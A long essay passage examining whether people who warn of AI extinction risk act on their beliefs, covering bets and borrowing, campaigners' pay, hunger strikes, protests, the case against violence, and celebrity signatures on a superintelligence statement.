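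AI might also change how much she needs her savings without causing extinction. She will need them more if it takes her job, and hardly at all if it makes everybody rich. People also reorganise their finances less than critics imagine when death is near. Those who learn that they have a fatal illness reportedly change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, and nobody infers that they doubt the diagnosis.

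### Borrowing and betting

Someone who believes that technology could cause human extinction might be expected to borrow heavily, because extinction would cancel the debt. Suppose a bank lends $100,000 for ten years at 5%, with a single repayment of $163,000 at the end. A borrower who sees a 10% chance of extinction before then expects to repay $147,000 on average, as if the interest rate were 3.9%. Few people would change their lives for that saving. At a 60% chance, the average repayment falls to $65,000, less than the amount borrowed, but the borrower would still have a 40% chance of living to owe the full $163,000. Most lenders also want monthly payments from the start, which removes much of the advantage. Borrowing to pay for a campaign would make more sense than borrowing to enjoy the time left, provided that the campaign could use the money.

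Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so they can gain only by getting the money first. Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by the start of 2030.

This amounts to a loan from Caplan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, with no repayment due if everyone dies. Somebody who could invest the $100 at 5% above inflation would have $189 by 2030, so he would expect to come out ahead if he thought the chance of extinction was above about 6%. Taking the bet is consistent with Yudkowsky's belief, but a much less worried person would have taken it too.

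Cowen has suggested betting against the market instead, by selling shares short (which pays if their price falls) or buying contracts that gain when prices swing wildly. This is good advice for someone who expects AI to cause a visible crisis before it kills anyone. But someone who expects AI companies to do well until they lose control of their AI should expect their shares to rise. Shares in Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, rose more than tenfold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, and anyone who bet against them out of fear of AI would have lost heavily.

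Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish describe a more promising trade in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise as the belief spreads, and a believer could profit by betting on that rise. But the bet would pay off only if other investors adopted the same view while the believer still had time to spend the winnings. Because the trade is a bet on public opinion as much as on AI, declining it is weak evidence of disbelief.

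### Yudkowsky's pay

In an online forum, a critic wrote that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was very low. A defender replied that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000 plus shares, and that Yudkowsky has twenty years of experience. The defender also thought that donors who shared Yudkowsky's outlook would keep paying him if he turned to a milder problem with AI. Another participant pointed out that few people outside Silicon Valley earn close to this much, even for work that needs rare skills.

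One commenter then said that if he were as worried as Yudkowsky, he would spend practically everything he earned above Soares's salary on reducing the danger, or about $365,000 a year by the critic's figures. A defender objected that a donor had wanted Yudkowsky to have the money, so it would be unfair to the donor to give it to somebody else. The commenter answered that he would tell the donor his plans in advance, and would refuse the money if the donor would fund more useful work instead.

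Yudkowsky's own answer was about a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, which he said had not come through MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him enough savings, after years of low pay, to say what he thought or change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for faster progress in AI, that controlling AI might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical work on alignment would probably not be finished in time, and MIRI turned largely to warning the public.

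This history is good evidence that he doesn't adjust his views to please donors. His reason for accepting the gift is also sound, because a campaigner who depends on his next pay cheque is easier to silence. But one gift can provide that security, so his reason doesn't explain why he would also need a high salary every year. The commenter's proposal seems right for any income beyond what keeps Yudkowsky independent and working well, if MIRI or another group could use the money. Refusing it would show that he keeps something for himself, as almost everyone does, but not that he made up the danger.

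### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Other campaigners have risked their health. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, put a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and began a hunger strike, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and he wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He also left a letter asking Amodei for a meeting.

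Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, began a second strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 5 September. In his first statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. Within days he had narrowed this to one demand, that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly promise to halt work on frontier models if all the other major companies in the West and China did the same. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for something that would help and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. The promise would have required little of DeepMind unless its rivals made one too.

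Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI in Amsterdam, joined Trazzi on the third day. Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter lasted 30 days. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that neither company responded, although Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the strikes. In London, a few researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices came over to talk, and many more walked past looking at the floor.

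Reichstadter thought his protest fitted the danger. "We are in an emergency," he wrote. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." Sheremet applied the "you would do more" argument to Hassabis, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and told Waite that anyone who says such a thing should act accordingly.

Reichstadter's thirty days without food are strong evidence that he believed what he said. They are weaker evidence of how he ranked AI against other dangers, because he had also fasted for two weeks over climate change in 2022. Hardly anyone had accused him of lying. Anthropic's leaders already said that AI might be catastrophic but disagreed with him about what to do, and evidence of his sincerity does little to settle that disagreement.

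Some people who share the strikers' fears opposed the strikes. In the forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, one commenter argued that the protest would mostly impress people who already agreed with it, and would encourage others to harm themselves to get the same attention. Another replied that critics had too little evidence to conclude that hunger strikes don't work. Elsewhere, an objector wrote that people who decide to risk their lives for a cause have usually miscalculated, and should be especially doubtful if others with the same values think they have.

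Trazzi's later record supports the last point. In 2026 he organised two marches on AI companies, which he could not have done if he had died on hunger strike in London. He also had some reason to feel encouraged about his demand. When a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause in January 2026, Hassabis answered, "I think so," according to Financial Express. Nobody knows whether the strike influenced him, and an interview answer is much weaker than the public promise Trazzi had asked for.

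### Marches, blockades and a second strike

Nearly 200 people, including Reichstadter, joined Trazzi's march in San Francisco in March 2026, and about 400 joined the one in July. Their demand, nearly the same as in London, was that the head of every major AI laboratory commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly did so. The July crowd was also protesting layoffs, rents and pollution, so its size is a poor measure of how many people would march over the risk of extinction alone.

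Other activists broke the law. Reichstadter and another member of PauseAI, a campaign group that forbids its members to take direct action, had helped found Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI's members blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and chained doors shut. In February 2026 Reichstadter, who had since left the group, was awaiting trial with another activist over protests at the offices a year earlier. Stop AI had welcomed the prospect of a trial because a jury of ordinary people would hear about the danger of extinction. 李 mentions reports that police have also arrested protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

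The philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. He thought people who commit it should accept the legal consequences, because doing so shows that they respect the law in general. Blocking a door and then waiting for the police fits this description. It inconveniences other people but leaves them unharmed and able to dispute it in court.

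On 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a new hunger strike outside its headquarters. He was protesting against recursive self-improvement. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would persuade him to stop. Four of them depend on Anthropic or on governments:

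1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, with an explanation of the danger.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty with another power.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses its executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.

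Callender would also stop if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health passed limits he had set in advance. At least one other protester joined him for a shorter fast.

The warning label is the most interesting of Callender's demands, because he was asking Anthropic to tell its customers, as it had already told investors in its prospectus, that AI might have such consequences. Customers would notice a label on a chatbot far more than a paragraph in a prospectus, so it might well hurt sales, but Anthropic would not have to stop building anything. His health limits were also sensible, because they let him take a serious risk without promising to die if the company ignored him.

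He was still there on 2 December, his tenth day. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) found a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their willingness to take drastic measures. One reason for such a gap is that they don't know whether drastic measures help.

### Whether disruptive protest wins support

Social scientists have mostly studied this question in other movements, and their results are mixed. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff showed Americans accounts of protests for several causes. Tactics such as blocking a motorway or damaging property made participants identify less with the protesters and support their movement less. The dilemma is that the same tactics attract more press coverage.

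But an unpopular group can make a moderate one look more attractive, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues tested this in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) by surveying more than 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news.

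Cathy Rogers, who worked on that study, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI campaigners could learn from the variety of tactics in the climate movement. Some climate groups try to change public opinion, while others press for specific local measures. By analogy, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more reasonable to politicians, even if they annoy people who work nearby. They might also make all AI campaigners look alike, since the public knows these groups much less well than it knows Friends of the Earth. Neither study covered hunger strikes, which disrupt almost nothing. If hunger strikes work, they do so by making the target feel responsible for the striker.

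### Why a larger risk does not license violence

In April 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's house in San Francisco at night. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes a criminal complaint alleging that he went from the house to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill the people inside. He had written online about the existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts the many strangers on social media who cheered the attack with people in the AI world, who were quick to condemn it.

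Singer's demanding view of sacrifice does not support violence, even if billions of lives are at stake, because it concerns what people should give up themselves, and an attacker imposes the sacrifice on others. Violence is also wrong for several other reasons, however large the stated risk is.

The attacker may be wrong about the danger. Experts' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty, and even Hinton says nobody knows how to calculate the figure. The attacker is even more likely to be wrong about the effect of his act. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that shutting down any one company, researcher or national data centre would not change where AI is heading, because others would carry on. He thinks only an international treaty restricting the specialised chips could. In a discussion titled *If you really believed X, you would do violence about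 it*, a commenter gave a less than 1% chance that AI development would stop if every leading company lost all its top executives. He thought violence would more likely than not make the danger worse.

Another participant replied that nobody acts on perfect knowledge, and that if extinction is likely enough, anything that might slow it down is worth trying. But an act that might slightly lower the chance of extinction might also slightly raise it, and with billions of lives at stake, the possible harm matters as much as the possible benefit.

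Violence could raise the risk by damaging the institutions that any agreement needs. A treaty on AI would require legislators willing to listen to campaigners, companies that let inspectors in, and governments that trust one another's reports. After an attack, legislators may treat everyone who warns about AI as a possible terrorist, and companies have a good excuse to keep outsiders out and tell them less. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, suggests that the backlash can be large. Nonviolent protests increased the Democratic vote nearby, while violent ones probably moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay questioned research of this kind, partly because academics' own opinions may affect how they phrase their results. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that violence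 works.

A further problem is that many people are making the same judgement separately. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper of that name. Suppose 100 people each consider a drastic act that would do harm, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 63%. Whoever acts is likely to be the person who made the worst mistake, and will feel as sure as anyone else. A rule that forbids everyone from acting on a private estimate protects against this, but only if it has no exception for people who feel certain.

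Attacking people would be wrong even if the expected benefits seemed to outweigh the harm. Laws on defending others usually allow force only when it is necessary to stop an imminent attack. An engineer at her desk is not attacking anyone, nobody can show that hurting her would save a life, and campaigners can still vote, strike, sue and lobby. Her right not to be hurt does not weaken when a stranger raises his estimate of extinction risk from 10% to 90%, because then anyone with a frightening enough theory could justify violence against anyone else.

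Campaigners who give the direst warnings have a particular duty to condemn violence, because some of their listeners may be desperate. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, expects it to become harder to convey how serious the danger is without encouraging threats or attacks. He also writes that the great majority of prominent people who fear extinction from AI have condemned violence for years. Some have also tried to prevent it. *You can't trust violence*, a 2026 post by someone who shares these fears, describes calling AI companies' security teams about a former leader of Stop AI who had disappeared after hinting at violence against OpenAI.

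### Whether rejecting violence shows disbelief

Some critics treat this restraint as proof of insincerity, saying that anyone who really thought AI would kill everyone would be attacking the companies. This argument also assumes that violence would reduce the danger and that believers would think it permissible. Neither assumption follows from a belief about what AI may do. Yudkowsky rejects the first outright, and someone who accepts it could still refuse to hurt anyone.

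Nobody argues that people who gave earlier warnings would have turned to violence if they had believed them. Einstein, Russell and Rotblat signed a manifesto saying that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Russell and Rotblat went on to help organise the Pugwash Conferences and argue for disarmament. None of the three attacked a weapons laboratory, and historians do not conclude from this that they were unworried about nuclear war.

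Yudkowsky's views on force also fit his stated belief better than the critics allow. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs that states would enforce by military means if necessary. Someone who did not take the danger seriously would hardly propose that. Many people find the proposal alarming because enforcing a ban against a nuclear power could start a war, and they are right to ask him how governments would avoid one. But state enforcement differs from violence by a man acting alone, because governments can debate a treaty in public, announce its penalties in advance and answer to courts and voters for how they enforce it.

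## Celebrities who lend their names

Governments are unlikely to enforce a ban on superintelligence unless enough people want one. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence to show that many people already wanted a ban. FLI had recruited a prince, several actors and a former White House strategist to sign it, along with the AI scientists who usually sign such documents.

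### What the signatories agreed to

The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A preamble lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to "even potential human extinction", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. It gives no probability, so the warning is of the "cannot be ruled out" form.

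More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and tens of thousands more added their names later. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly America's most senior military officer, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and an adviser to the Pope. Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. The entertainers included Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed too. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

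People could sign the statement on its website or through the campaign platform Eko, according to plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Signers did not have to give money, do any work or stop using AI.

The comments that some signatories supplied show that they did not all have the same danger in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, cited the developers' own view that the technology might cause extinction. He also described the proposal as a request for adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense, although its text is a call for a prohibition. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. He did not say that he expected everyone to die, so it would be odd to tell him that he would do more if he really believed it.

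Few of the entertainers seem to have made superintelligence a lasting cause. Gordon-Levitt was more active than most. In December 2025 he helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, which campaigns over the use of artists' work and the future of their jobs. After signing, Bannon continued to oppose attempts to stop American states from regulating AI. Both men's later activity fits the concerns they had expressed. FLI did much more to follow up on the statement, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

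Alongside the statement, FLI published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was shown to be safe, or should never be developed. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development. His figure would then include the 16% of adults whom Bryson Gillette classed as content for work on superhuman AI to continue under current conditions, and another 16% classed as ambiguous.

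### Live Aid and its results

The best-known celebrity campaign of the last century asked for money, which is much easier to count. In late 1984 the Irish singer Bob Geldof saw a BBC report on famine in Ethiopia. He and Midge Ure recorded a charity single, and on 13 July 1985 they staged Live Aid, with concerts in London and Philadelphia. The organisers said well over a billion people watched. Nobody could measure that reliably, but broadcasters showed the concerts in most of the world.

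Reports soon after the concerts put the money raised at about £40 million, and later estimates that include all the money that followed from them reach about £150 million. The Band Aid Trust, which Geldof had helped set up, spent the money on food, transport and longer-term projects.

The effect on policy is harder to establish. Geldof embarrassed Margaret Thatcher's government over the tax it was collecting on the single, and the government eventually gave an equivalent sum to the appeal. But Western governments had already increased their food aid after the BBC report, months before Live Aid. In 2005 Geldof helped organise Live 8, which asked governments for policies rather than viewers for money. Leaders of the G8 countries met days later and promised large increases in aid to Africa, but they had delivered only about half of the promised increase by 2010. They also confirmed debt relief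 that their finance ministers had agreed three weeks before the concerts.

Critics say Live Aid treated a famine caused partly by war as if drought were the only cause. Ethiopia's government was fighting rebels in the worst-affected regions, and it forcibly moved about 600,000 people to the south. Tens of thousands died. The writer David Rieff argued in 2005 that relief money had helped the government carry out the resettlement. Médecins Sans Frontières denounced the resettlement and was expelled, while most agencies stayed and kept quiet so that they could keep feeding people. They probably saved many lives. A more damaging allegation, that rebels had spent Band Aid's money on weapons, was not substantiated, and the BBC apologised in 2010 for giving the impression that it was true.

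The charity VSO also complained about what Live Aid taught its audience. In a survey VSO published in 2002, 80% of British people strongly associated the developing world with famine, disaster and Western aid. Live Aid was not the only cause, but VSO blamed it enough to call the report *The Live Aid Legacy*.

Geldof gave the cause much of his time for years, but most of the musicians gave an afternoon, and several sold more records afterwards. Barojan's *Measuring The Effectiveness of Celebrity Activism* calls the first kind of involvement celebrity advocacy and the second celebrity endorsement. In those terms, Geldof was an advocate, and a celebrity who only signed FLI's statement is an endorser. The musicians' afternoon of singing still raised money because viewers could telephone and donate at once, whereas people who agreed with FLI's statement could do little except sign it.

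### Whether celebrities move the news and the public

*Star Power* (2008), by Trevor Thrall and seven colleagues, tested the belief that famous supporters get a cause into the news. The team studied how widely a sample of environmental groups used celebrities and what news coverage the celebrities' efforts received. Celebrities were involved with a wide range of groups, but were less useful for making news than campaigners had assumed. Thrall's team thought celebrities were more valuable for reaching fans through entertainment media and for mobilising people who already had some interest.

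Markham (2014), in *Celebrity Advocacy and Public Engagement*, takes this as fairly strong evidence that celebrity advocacy does not work. That goes too far, because a group can gain money or volunteers from a singer's fans even if no newspaper reports it. Counts of newspaper articles are also incomplete. LSE's *Charities and celebrities* (2011) warned that its figures for British newspapers left out the Star, the Express and the Daily Mail, as well as the magazines, television programmes and websites where celebrities do much of their work.

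Harvey's doctoral dissertation at the University of Kansas reached a more favourable conclusion. His analysis of news coverage over time found that celebrities who spoke up on a public issue produced larger spikes in attention than politicians, and that attention increased with the number of celebrities. The results were mixed when politicians and celebrities acted together. In an experiment, celebrities could also be at least as persuasive as politicians, mostly on less divisive issues.

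These results are compatible, because a short spike in coverage may be larger than a politician could produce and still leave a campaign with little coverage over a year. The launch of FLI's statement suggests how such a spike comes about. The headline of O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, names four signatories, none of whom is an AI researcher.

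In *Signifying the Public* (2015), Dan Brockington and Spensor Henson used focus groups and surveys of more than 1,000 British people to study whether the public notices celebrities' support for charities. Most people knew the major charities well, but 66% could not link any celebrity with any of seven well-known charities. Focus group participants tended to explain their giving by personal connections, such as a relative's illness. Yet people often believed that celebrities influenced everyone else. Brockington and Henson concluded that this belief, which politicians and business leaders share, gives celebrities access to powerful people even when the public pays them little attention.

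The 66% suggests that few people would remember which actors signed an open letter. It doesn't show that the charities' celebrity supporters had no effect, because someone who can't name them may still have given money after seeing one on television.

### Who persuades people about AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, made an early attempt to measure the effect of AI warnings. For its *Paper Summary*, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. In each survey, participants read or watched one media item. Before and after doing so, they listed events that might cause human extinction in the next century. Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as raised if AI was new to the second list or higher on it than before.

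One item was a video of Elon Musk saying he had tried to warn people, and another was by PewDiePie, a Swedish YouTuber with more than 100 million subscribers. CNN and CNBC items featured Stephen Hawking. Across the ten surveys, awareness rose among 26% to 64% of participants, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

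The CNN video did unusually well, and one reader suggested this was because of Hawking's reputation for genius. Another replied that the CNBC article was mostly about Hawking and had an unremarkable effect, while most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker few viewers would have known. Barrat may have just explained the danger well.

With 50 people in each survey, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If all ten items had worked equally well, chance alone would typically have spread the results over about 21 points. They were spread over 38, so some items probably did work better than others, but the samples are too small to rank Musk against PewDiePie. The surveys also had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question before and after a video about AI can guess what the researcher hopes to see.

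A second round in April 2023 tested seven more items, again on 50 people each. Awareness rose for 52% of those who read an article in The Economist, for 48% of those who watched Stuart Russell on CNN, and for only about 30% of those who saw either of two items from Fox News. Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade more people. But two articles in *Time* differed in their effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, while a piece by two other writers raised it by 4. Those readers were presumably responding more to the argument or its tone than to the magazine.

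Hoes and Gilardi ran far larger experiments, with a control group that saw no headlines, to test whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. The other participants read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten all of them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the three experiments, but people still worried more about immediate harms.

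One result hinted at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of significant after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. There is therefore little reason to doubt the overall finding of no distraction, but a later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that such warnings might still affect funding. The experiments did not test whether it matters who gives the warning.

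Campaigners who want action need to do more than raise concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. It also notes that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after famous scientists had signed statements about it. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. A year later, Jacob Coxon's post warning of extinction reached a huge audience, but it has not yet produced a mass movement.

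People who choose to attend an event about extinction are easier to persuade. After the Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book in March 2026, the median risk estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of those with little prior knowledge raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. Newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have been easier to sway.

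Americans in FLI's poll most often said they trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody, as did 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term effects. Americans still see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to a 2025 study described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Opinions of AI science are also less divided by party, which gives campaigners a reason to recruit from both sides before that changes.

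No published experiment seems to have compared an actor's warning about AI with a scientist's or a founder's. *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) has a similar design. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each saw a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, AI companies, the government and popular science influencers. Researchers could easily replace one of those sources with a film star.

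### How a celebrity's warning differs from an expert's

Hinton understands how AI works, so his signature is evidence about it. Fry's signature mainly shows whom he believes. If Hinton convinced him, someone who has already heard Hinton learns almost nothing new about the danger from Fry. Seven hundred signatures therefore represent far fewer than 700 independent assessments.

People can still learn something about politics from celebrities' signatures. FLI's preamble, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, states that the aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the rush. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. A Republican senator who is privately worried about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking like a left-wing crank. Bannon's name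 next to Rice's on the list makes the senator less likely to look like one, so it may help more here than another Nobel laureate's name would.

People who warn about AI also differ in how much they have contributed to the danger and in what they can do about it. Prince Harry has never trained an AI model, whereas Hinton helped to invent the methods and Sam Altman's company is building the next models. Altman can delay a model, Hinton can explain to legislators why they should make him do it, and Harry can ask them to listen to experts like Hinton.

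Many entertainers have a personal stake in what happens with AI. Actors and musicians may lose work to it, and Fry complained in 2023 that somebody had used it to copy his voice from his *Harry Potter* audiobooks. Will.i.am, by contrast, founded a company that makes AI tools for creative people. These interests don't show that their warnings are insincere. But an actor who would gain from restrictions on AI is not quite the neutral bystander that a campaign might like to present, and a founder who would gain from fast progress isn't neutral about its dangers either.

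### Whether a signature is enough

Most of the entertainers owe only a duty of beneficence, so they have considerable choice about how to help. Fry has campaigned on mental health for many years. If he spends most of his time on that and only a minute lending his name to FLI, he does not seem to have wronged anyone. By Liam Murphy's fair-share standard, a signature on AI may be a reasonable part of Fry's total contribution to good causes. Under Peter Singer's strong principle, he would have to do far more, as would almost everyone.

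A celebrity who signs a statement should know roughly what it asks for, be honest about how much he understands, and avoid working against it. For example, an actor who signed FLI's statement and then took a large fee to advertise a company trying to build superintelligence would be helping to fund what he had asked governments to prohibit.

A founder's position is different because he has a duty that comes from contributing to the risk. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies went on training larger models. They resemble a factory owner who signs a petition for clean water while his plant is still leaking. Signing does not fix the leak, but it lets him warn the neighbours, makes it awkward for him to deny the problem later, and may even fulfil a professional duty to report a hazard.

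If Altman had also signed the 2025 statement, his signature would have been stronger evidence that he meant it than Harry's was. Harry risked little by signing, but Altman would have been asking governments to forbid something his company was trying to build, and investors would have wanted an explanation. He could have kept building it without hypocrisy until the ban applied to everyone, but he would have had to help bring the ban about. He could have given legislators evidence from inside his company, accepted inspections, and refused to fund campaigns against politicians who proposed such a law. If he had done none of these, it would have been reasonable to conclude that he had signed for the publicity.

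Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, who can't withdraw their discoveries, fall somewhere between the celebrities and the founders. Hinton has retired, and explaining the danger is one of the most useful things he can still do. Signing a statement takes him no longer than it takes Fry. He has met his obligation better than the founders have, mainly because he has spent years explaining his reasons.

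### The objection that fame is power

Expecting celebrities only to lend their names may let them off too lightly, because they can influence people in ways that others can't. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 primaries. They compared counties where her magazine and the books she recommended sold well with counties where they didn't. After Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that she carried a gene linked to breast cancer and had chosen a double mastectomy, genetic testing among American women rose by 64% within about three weeks. The National Interest's *Foreign Policy Goes Glam* argues that celebrities' interest in world politics has changed what governments say and do. If Prince Harry could influence AI policy anything like this much, adding his name to a website seems like very little.

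The objection is right about celebrities who have that kind of power, but fewer have it than it implies. Winfrey had spent two decades earning her viewers' trust, and Jolie was describing her own body. Their audiences also knew what to do next, which was to vote or to ask a doctor for a test. A musician who warns about superintelligence has no comparable experience to draw on and can't give listeners a similarly clear next step. If Brockington and Henson are right, most of the public won't remember the warning.

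How easily a signatory could be replaced also matters. One more actor on a list of 700 names adds almost nothing, and another could easily take his place. Very few people could have replaced Bannon, because few others who share his politics have both an audience like his and an interest in AI. That gives him a stronger reason than Fry to do more than sign, and to some extent he has done more.

Celebrities who misunderstand the problem can also do harm. Geldof's campaigning saved lives, but critics think it also helped direct a great deal of money into a war that many donors knew little about. An AI campaign led by a singer could focus public attention on killer robots, or on a law that sounds strict but accomplishes nothing. Most celebrities therefore have a reason to stay close to what experts tell them, for example by lending their names to a text that scientists have checked.

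This excuse is weaker for celebrities who can get a meeting with a minister. Brockington and Henson think this kind of access is what famous people really have. Using it takes hours rather than years. A prince who believes that superintelligence may lead to extinction could bring Bengio to such a meeting and let him do most of the talking.
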